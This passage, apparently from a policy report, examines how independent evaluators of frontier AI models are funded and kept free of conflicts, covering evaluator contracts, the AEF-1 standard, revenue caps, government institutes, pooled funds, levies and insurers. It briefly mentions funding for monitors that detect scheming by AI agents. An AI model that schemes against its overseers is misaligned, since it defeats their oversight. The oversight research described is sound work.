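These rules seem hard to reconcile with the approval clause in OpenAI's excerpts. Still, SecureBio has assessed several unreleased OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. It may have negotiated a narrower clause, or OpenAI may never have objected to anything SecureBio wanted to publish. In the second case, SecureBio would have no right to publish if OpenAI did object.

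SecureBio also controls what clients learn about its tests. It keeps one set of tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest. A model trained on the other tasks would probably do suspiciously well on them. SecureBio doesn't give firms the solutions to its private tests and reports only overall scores, so a firm can't work out which tasks to train its model for.

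Epoch AI accepted different terms for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and can read most of. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's role. It acknowledged OpenAI's support only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote questions hadn't known who was paying.

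Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied to the criticism in January 2025. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch, and he accepted that it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise, but the mathematicians had agreed to take part without knowing a fact that might have changed their decision, and readers of the first announcement couldn't take the conflict of interest into account.

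OpenAI could have bought the same questions under a contract that let Epoch AI name its client from the first day, so the fee itself wasn't the main problem. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreement with industry. It still works for OpenAI, which in 2026 commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool to check answers to a related set of unsolved problems. Anyone reading an OpenAI score on FrontierMath can now find these contracts on Epoch AI's website, although Epoch AI may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list.

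### AEF-1 and the conflicts it misses

Individual evaluators can't easily insist on good terms if a competitor will accept worse ones. A common standard reduces this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published one called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes a checklist. SecureBio helped write it and follows it by refusing contingent funding, giving developers no organisational or financial control over its work, and disclosing other conflicts. METR has also adopted it. SecureBio charges some developers and METR charges none, so the standard evidently doesn't require evaluators to refuse fees.

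The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says it requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company being tested owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He finds it lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

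He illustrates this with an invented, satirical case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. A charity belonging to one of the company's investors funds the organisation. During an evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. Few real evaluators will have so many conflicts at once, but a job offer alone is quite likely because developers regularly hire evaluators' staff. Such an offer could be worth more to an individual than any fee is to their employer.

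Contracts can limit where evaluators work after an assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator can't join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. American rules for nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and financial auditors already include such periods. But people may be reluctant to become evaluators if the job bars them from the best-paying employers in their field for a year or more.

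Future access is much harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. No rule in a contract for one evaluation can remove that worry, because the developer remains free to choose someone else next time. The objection applies equally to donor-funded evaluators such as METR. Only a long contract or a legal right of access would remove the worry, and the contract would do so only until it came up for renewal.

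Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the Forum's twelve member organisations in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, for their ties to industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which manages one of the funds that support METR.

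Such careers don't show that anyone has softened a finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone with past links to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the expertise. It prefers disclosure and case-by-case management. Still, evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves and had an interest in conditions they could already meet. An outside body with no need for developers' goodwill might have written stricter ones.

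### How many clients an evaluator needs

A revenue-dependence cap limits the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one client. It is meant to weaken the threat of a lost contract by ensuring that the evaluator can afford to lose any client. Accounting rules in several countries use similar thresholds, often 10 or 15 per cent.

A cap on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client is awkward for AI because it requires the evaluator to have several clients. If an evaluator has *n* clients who pay equal amounts, and no other income, each supplies 1/*n* of the total. Keeping that share at or below a cap *c* requires at least 1/*c* clients, so a 15 per cent cap requires seven and a 10 per cent cap requires ten.

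There may not be that many frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. An evaluator paid equally by all six would get 16.7 per cent of its income from each, which exceeds even the more generous cap. Only four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

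An evaluator can still comply if it has enough other income. If that income is a share *d* of its total, each client supplies (1 − *d*)/*n*, so *d* must be at least 1 − *nc*.

| Equal developer clients | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed under a 15% cap | Other income needed under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% | 40% |
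| 7 | 14.3% | None | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

These are the most favourable cases, because real clients rarely pay equal amounts. If one of six developers bought twice as much work as each of the others, it would supply 29 per cent of the total. A new evaluator would break any cap with its first contract, so a workable rule would have to exempt new evaluators for a few years.

The other income could come from donors, governments or companies outside frontier AI. Epoch AI, for example, also has two investment firms as clients. Varied income makes losing a client less damaging, but most of Epoch's work for clients is research and consulting. An organisation that only tests unreleased frontier models has few other customers for its skills.

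Large professional firms can easily satisfy a cap. Anthropic plans to invest roughly $200 million a year, and even if Accenture received all of that as fees, it would be well under 1 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue, which is in the tens of billions of dollars. But Accenture's specialist unit, Faculty, is far smaller and might come to depend on Anthropic for much of its income. Faculty's managers could then fear losing the contract even though the loss would barely affect Accenture as a whole. A cap would therefore have to apply to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to its parent company.

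A cap also doesn't help if every developer avoids evaluators with a reputation for harshness, because an evaluator with ten clients then has the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator with one.

### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

The clearest legal rule on payment comes from outside frontier AI, and it makes the audited company pay under contract rules. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes the largest platforms and search engines undergo independent audits "at their own expense and at least once a year". The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and can't have audited it for more than ten years in a row.

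The laws on frontier AI are less clear about who pays. Under Illinois's SB 315, large frontier developers must "retain a third party" every year for an independent audit of whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. Retaining an auditor ordinarily means hiring and paying one, so each developer will probably pay an auditor of its own choice. But the phrase doesn't specify who pays, and a developer could perhaps retain an auditor paid from a common fund.

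The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This makes the developer responsible for getting the evaluations done but doesn't specify who funds them. A developer could pay an evaluator, give free access to one funded by donors, or work with a public institute.

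The meaning of "independent" under the code was still unsettled in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators should have, particularly when a developer engages them. The Commission's AI Office has since presented a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The June notice excluded experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations under the EU's AI Act. That arrangement is closer to the third position on funding because a public authority chooses the evaluators.

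Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. Standards and a register can keep unqualified firms out of the market, but neither changes who pays the evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who backed both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess and that this can create a conflict of interest.

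Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems to have evaluators working inside them, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Their report was due in November 2026. Requiring embedded evaluators would make the question of how they are paid more urgent, because developers would have to admit evaluators but might still choose which ones.

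The White House accord contains the loosest commitment. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and that wording doesn't specify who selects the auditor, who pays or what makes it independent. A company could keep the promise by signing a strict contract on SecureBio's terms or by using a consultancy it already employs for other work.

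| Measure | Who engages the auditor or evaluator | What the quoted or reported terms establish about payment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | The platform pays, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must "retain" a third party | Implied that the developer pays, but not stated |
| EU code of practice | The developer must ensure that outside evaluations happen | Unspecified |
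| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies contract with evaluators | Standards and a register, with no payer identified |
| White House accord | The company, voluntarily | Unspecified |

### Paying evaluators who work inside a developer

The September 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators were mainly about access. Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to hosting them, with continuing access that included desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything specific.

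The case for developer funding is stronger for embedded evaluators than for occasional tests. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, took one person three weeks, which a donor can easily fund. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with reports at least every quarter. That would require permanent teams at several companies, and the cost would rise with how much each developer had to hide or explain. But each developer would then be paying evaluators who share an office, month after month, with the employees they assess.

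On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them. It also asks evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. It doesn't take a position on whether developers, donors or governments should pay.

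Two of its conditions would still restrict a developer that did pay. The first is that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. This mainly affects large consultancies, which have the staff for the job but sell many other services. Accenture could meet every rule about its evaluation fee and still fail this condition if it earned substantial sums from other work for Anthropic. It would then have an incentive to protect the wider relationship, which the evaluation contract could not remove.

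The second condition is protection from retaliation, including "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded" after an unflattering report. A fixed fee is not enough if the developer can cancel the contract. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgets, a team of 20 costs about $9.3 million a year. If the developer can end the contract with 30 days' notice, the team can count on only about $760,000 after publishing a damaging report. With a year's notice, paid in full even if the developer stops the evaluators' work immediately, the team can count on the full $9.3 million.

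A long notice period also protects evaluators who have become lazy or incompetent. The contract could allow dismissal for poor work but leave the decision to someone other than the managers under assessment, such as an arbitrator or the developer's board. The board would be a better choice than the managers, but it is still part of the company. An arbitrator would be more independent, though a dispute over the quality of an AI evaluation might take months and require experts from the evaluator's own small field.

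Money can't prevent evaluators from growing too close to their hosts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators between assessments, or having colleagues outside the developer review their findings. With rotation, each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and the payer has to fund that time. Outside review is cheaper and keeps experienced people in place, but the reviewers see only what the embedded team shows them.

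The outline of Anthropic's payment arrangement is public, while OpenAI's pledge left payment open. If OpenAI applies the policy it published in 2025, it will offer to pay its embedded evaluators, and those with enough donor funding will be able to decline.

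## The case for having a fund, an insurer or a government choose and pay

A developer that signs a strict contract with an evaluator still decides whom to hire next time. It can pick a firm with a reputation for leniency, let a harsh firm's contract lapse, or dismiss the firm early and pay out the notice period. None of this breaks a rule against contingent fees. On the third view of funding, these powers are more dangerous than the developer's payment, so somebody else should hold them. Students can pay exam fees without raising the same concern because they don't choose their examiners.

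In the previous section's example, a harsh report cost an evaluator $270,000 in expected income because it made one developer less likely to hire the evaluator again. If a fund made the next three hiring decisions and ignored the developer's annoyance, the same report would cost the evaluator nothing, even if the developer paid just as much as before.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and that any resulting bias may be unconscious. An auditor who would never take a bribe may still interpret ambiguous evidence in a client's favour.

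However, having a fund, an insurer or a government choose the evaluator doesn't give the evaluator access to unreleased models, because the developer still controls that access. Proposals for pooled funds would do more to improve how evaluators are chosen than to get them access.

### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, AI policy researchers, published a detailed plan for such a fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They based it on the TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. After a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association later became the first TÜV.

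Under the plan, each leading developer would pay 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mainly data centres and chips. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would then run the fund and select and pay the evaluators.

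The fund would accept only evaluators with strong internal security and a record of red-teaming, and it would keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The plan doesn't specify who would impose those sanctions. A voluntary fund could expel a member, but a company that resents its evaluators might want to leave anyway.

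Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate, so that none works with one developer for too long. They cite the British rules for listed companies, which generally require a company to put its audit out to tender after ten years and change audit firms after twenty. Ten years is far too long in a field where a model may be obsolete within a year. With two-year terms and three evaluators qualified to test for biological risks, the first evaluator would return to a developer after four years away. If only one were qualified, rotation would be impossible, so the fund might have to spend its early money training new evaluators.

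Somebody also has to match evaluators to models. A lottery among qualified evaluators would be hard for developers to influence, but it could assign a hacking specialist to a biology test. A committee could match skills to risks, but developers could lobby it. As a compromise, a committee could draw up a short list of suitable evaluators and pick one at random.

### What 0.05 per cent would raise

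Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, by applying their proposed rate of 0.05 per cent to capital expenditures of $19 billion to $100 billion. But they used each company's total capital expenditure, while the proposed rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI. The totals include other spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, so the estimates were upper limits even in 2025.

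The ceiling is now much higher. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditures of about $725 billion for the year. At 0.05 per cent, that would raise $363 million. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had increased its plan to about $220 billion, so it would contribute at most $110 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this spending is for general-purpose AI, so the table shows how much would be raised if that share were larger or smaller.

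| Share of the $725 billion spent on general-purpose AI | Raised from the four companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $363 million | $91 million |
| 75% | $272 million | $68 million |
| 50% | $181 million | $45 million |
| 25% | $91 million | $23 million |

Even the 50 per cent case would pay for all existing evaluators, which together cost about $140 million a year by the first section's rough estimate. That case would still come to less than half of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest each year.

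But capital expenditure is an awkward basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent doesn't count as the tenant's capital expenditure. Under the formula as written, Microsoft and Amazon would pay for the data centres, while the companies that train some of the most capable models would pay very little. A charge on all spending on computing for AI, owned or rented, would be fairer. Developers would then have to disclose that spending to the fund, which would need accountants to check it.

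The plan also relies on developers being willing to pay. A developer that stays out pays nothing and still benefits if the fund makes the public more confident in AI. A developer that joins can threaten to leave if it dislikes its evaluator. That threat is to the fund rather than to a single evaluator, but it could still make the fund's managers cautious.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have already tried pooling money on a small scale. On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million and lists four philanthropic contributors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The last three also give directly to METR or Epoch AI.

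Meridian Prime, an outside organization, administered the fund for its first grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum now manages the fund itself, so the developers' own industry body controls the money, which is the arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie wanted to avoid.

Researchers apply to the fund for grants. For its latest round, it invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. It funded 11 of more than 100 proposals with a total of over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. The average grant was about $455,000, roughly what AVERI budgets per staff member per year.

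Several of the grants pay for tests. SecureBio is developing evaluations of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. Apollo Research received money for monitors that are meant to detect scheming by AI agents and that have no access to the model's internals. Other grants fund work less related to evaluation, such as a University of Toronto study of how sanctions regulate groups of AI systems.

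None of these grants pays an evaluator to check a particular developer's claims. The fund shows that competing developers will jointly fund research, but they might be much less willing to pay for someone they didn't choose to inspect their unreleased models.

Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work inside Anthropic, also won a grant for automated red-teaming on biological risks. It can therefore receive some of Anthropic's money through a fund and far more through a direct contract. An evaluator in that position may still fear losing the direct contract, no matter how independently the fund chooses its grantees.

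### Levies and the auditor of auditors

A levy would stop developers from opting out. The best-known American example funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The PCAOB sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the firms that do them, and can fine those firms or bar them from the work.

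The PCAOB draws up a budget each year, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, must approve. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies above a certain size, divided in proportion to their market value. Brokers and dealers pay a smaller part. If an AI overseer funded this way needed $30 million a year, and one developer accounted for 40 per cent of whatever measure the law used, that developer would owe $12 million and couldn't reduce the bill by complaining about an inspection.

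But this levy pays the overseer, and listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying the PCAOB would therefore keep the "auditee pays" arrangement and add a check on the auditors.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Can a developer stop contributing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style levy | The developer | The developer | It can change auditor, but it must pay for the overseer |
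| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | The fund | Yes, by leaving |
| Levy that pays for audits | The body that administers the levy | The same body | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of audits.

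An overseer can make leniency unprofitable if it re-examines enough audits and is good enough at detecting softened reports. Suppose an auditor gains $270,000 in expected income by softening a report, but would lose $5 million in business if the overseer found out. If the overseer re-examines one audit in ten and always detects a softened report, the auditor's expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the gain. If the overseer detects only half of the softened reports it re-examines, the expected loss falls to $250,000, which is less than the gain.

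The history of financial auditing gives some reason to doubt that a levy-funded overseer is enough while companies still choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite rubber stamping in the years before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about letting companies hire their auditors. If they are right about that period, the problem persisted even though the PCAOB, which is funded by a levy, had been inspecting audit firms for several years by 2008.

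A levy could instead pay the auditors themselves, which would amount to Koivula and Tlaie's fund with compulsory contributions. Brundage and colleagues list this as an alternative to "auditee pays" and think that even a small levy could support a much larger auditing industry. Paying for the audits would cost more than a PCAOB-style levy, which funds an overseer that needs to check only a sample of them.

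### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability loses money when an auditor misses a danger, so Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural clients for auditors. The insurer would choose an auditor and use the findings to set the developer's premium. The developer would still bear the cost in the end, but the auditor would answer to the insurer, which wants an accurate estimate of the risk.

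If a policy pays out up to $500 million and the chance of a full claim is 2 per cent a year, those claims cost the insurer $10 million a year on average. If an audit shows that better safeguards have cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected cost falls to $5 million. The insurer can spend $1 million on the audit, lower the premium by $3 million and still be $1 million better off on average.

The 2 per cent and the 1 per cent are hard to estimate. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Suppose six developers had each operated for four years without a catastrophic claim. A yearly risk of 12 per cent per developer would still produce a clean record about one time in twenty, because 0.88 to the power of 24 is about 0.05. The record alone could hardly rule out any risk below 12 per cent. On the $500 million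 policy, a fair premium before costs could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $60 million a year.

An audit can partly replace the missing history. An auditor might find, for example, that a safeguard fails in 3 per cent of attempts. However good the auditor's work, the insurer would still have to estimate how many people will attack the safeguard, how many of those can do serious damage, and what a court would make the developer pay.

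Losses that happen together are a separate problem for an insurer. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 in a year, expects to pay $1 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $1.4 million. If instead all the customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one flaw hits them all, the expected cost is still $1 million. But in a bad year the insurer owes $100 million, so it has to keep enough capital to pay that amount.

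Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks, being systemic and global, are harder to insure against than car accidents. The boiler owners they admire had an easier task because one boiler's explosion did not cause others. They conclude that insurance needs strong liability laws, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for those risks.

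Policy limits weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If a disaster does $50 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss. It may send auditors to look for data leaks and faulty business software, which produce frequent claims within the limit, and give less attention to catastrophes. A developer could also shop for the insurer with the least demanding auditor. A lax insurer should eventually lose money on claims, but if disasters are rare it could collect premiums for many years first.

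### Britain's institute and its contractors

Governments can employ evaluators themselves or choose and pay outside ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, does both.

In October 2024 the institute set up a fund to buy dangerous-capability tests from outsiders, aiming to "massively" increase its stock. According to DSIT (2025), the institute's parent ministry for science and technology, the company Smarter Society won the £2.3 million contract to administer the fund. The contract ran for just over five months, from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025.

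A larger contract followed on 1 July 2025, making Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, the institute's partner for research and evaluations on hacking and on models' ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial value of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. The ministry received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the decision, price for 20 per cent and social value for 10 per cent. Independence from AI developers was not a separate criterion, though the ministry may have considered it under quality.

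The institute also pays outsiders to check its own methods. In October 2025 it hired the French non-profit SaferAI for about £64,000 to review how it assesses risk, according to the government procurement site Find a Tender. There was only one bid, and the ministry's justification was an absence of competition for technical reasons. Freedom to choose doesn't help a public client much if only one organisation can do the job.

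### CAISI's budget

The American institute, CAISI, has less than an eighth of the British institute's budget, at $1.30 to the pound. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement accompanying the budget law allotted "up to" that amount, Federal Budget IQ reported.

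The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, under a plan presented by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI (NIST 2026). (Other accounts put the starting budget at $10 million.) A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would make CAISI permanent in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. He had proposed that sum in an amendment and then withdrawn it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require.

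A bill like Obernolte's allows spending, but Congress still has to grant the money each year. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but a 12 November version of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still marked as a draft.

CAISI also buys outside work. SecureBio (2026) reports that it won a CAISI contract for biological evaluations and later a similar one from the European Union. SecureBio also charges some companies, so an evaluator that a government has chosen carefully can still be paid by the developers the government wants tested.

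### The European AI Office's contracts

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has the clearest legal authority. It can evaluate models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability, all powers that a donor or a voluntary fund lacks. In the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the office sought contractors to help it use its powers under the law.

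The tender was worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology budget. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. Five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
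- cyber attacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot was for software and cloud infrastructure to run tests on AI agents.

Contractors on the risk lots must hold workshops with the AI Office, work out scenarios and thresholds for each risk, and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. They must also build new tests that stay private to the Commission. The AI Office can order more expensive work as needed, including red-teaming and uplift studies.

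A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI announced the award on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its main partners on the three-year project are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the consortium also has three subcontractors. SecureBio will adapt its existing virology test, write new tests, and measure how well human experts do on them.

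The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical lot, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. It covers risk models, a compliance toolkit, regular monitoring, and evaluations as the AI Office needs them.

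| Public client | Contractor | Work | Value | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | Awarded October 2024, ended March 2025 |
| UK AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £2.5 million initially, £5 million in total | Signed July 2025 |
| UK AISI | SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | About £64,000 | Signed October 2025 |
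| European AI Office | FAR.AI and partners | CBRN risk models and tests | Part of €9.08 million | Announced February 2026, three years |
| European AI Office | Technopolis and partners | Sociotechnical risk models and tests | Part of €9.08 million | January 2026 to end of 2028 |

The winners' announcements don't give the value of each lot. If the Commission divided the money equally, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The six organisations working on CBRN risks would then have roughly €84,000 a year each, which wouldn't pay for one full-time expert at AVERI's rates. The actual division is probably unequal, but the total is small for a continent-wide check on the world's largest technology companies.

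The field is also so small that these payers fund some of the same evaluators. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor on the CBRN lot, all received money from the AI Safety Fund as well. A regulator that refused every evaluator funded by developers, even indirectly, would have excluded half of that consortium.

### Antitrust and the fund's board

Competition law limits what rivals may do together, and a pooled fund could conflict with it. Frontier developers are nearly the only customers for tests of unreleased frontier models, so if they set evaluators' fees together, they could keep them low. If the fund circulated its reports, each developer could learn what its competitors were about to release.

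Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit administrator would help with these concerns. It would have to set fees without the contributors' involvement and keep each developer's information from the others. A levy should carry less risk, because the law would fix the contributions and rival developers would have less to agree on.

Independence from one developer is easier to achieve than independence from the industry. If contributions were proportional to capital expenditure, Amazon could supply roughly 30 per cent of the money raised from the four companies above, double the 15 per cent cap from the previous section. Even without a board seat, a large contributor could worry the fund's managers because it could threaten to leave.

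Some of these problems have remedies. Contributors could commit their money for five years at a time, with no right to withdraw it over an evaluator's findings, and the board could exclude contributors' staff from decisions about who evaluates whom. The fund could also publish those decisions and its reasons. Civil-society members of the board would need pay and expert help, since otherwise the industry's representatives would know far more than they did about the questions before the board.

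### Political pressure

Governments have their own interests in evaluation results. NIST's budget plan presents CAISI's expansion as a way to promote worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". That mission may make it awkward for CAISI to publish a damaging report on an American model.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Trump administration treated CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

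The last of these is the strongest evidence against relying on a single public payer. The American government stopped its own evaluator's reports altogether, whereas there is no documented case of OpenAI using its approval clause to suppress an unfavourable finding. The administration may have had reasons other than dislike of particular findings, but the public still lost the reports.

CAISI's staff also lack the authority to make anyone act on their findings. Transformer reports that they seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted it, and that their evaluation had little influence on the decision. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence inside its government. The documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found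 by CAISI.

A levy protects an overseer from yearly budget votes, but politicians can still influence the overseer through appointments. The president appoints the members of the SEC, which approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board. In 2021, the SEC removed the board's chairman. Long fixed terms and a legal duty to publish would protect an overseer more than its source of funding does.

### Finding people who can do the work

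Developers know their models best, and an outside official may choose an evaluator who doesn't understand those models. Governments also struggle to hire experts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to be able to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

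The shortage is uneven. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. The European AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

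A small office can hire contractors for expertise it lacks, as the AI Office has done for biology. The office still needs staff who can tell whether a contractor's test is good. Otherwise the official choosing an evaluator has to rely on reputation, and because the field is so small, that often means asking the evaluators about each other.

### AVERI's unanswered question

Brundage and colleagues considered most of these options in their January 2026 paper for AVERI but declined to recommend any. Besides insurers, levies and a pool run by a regulator, they list payment by business customers in high-stakes or regulated industries, as well as combinations of these methods. A hospital group that buys an AI system wants to know whether the system works safely, so the group has a better motive than the seller to pay for an honest audit. But each customer would prefer that another customer pay.

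They held back because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The best-known test, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, comes from a very different industry. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, and they call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

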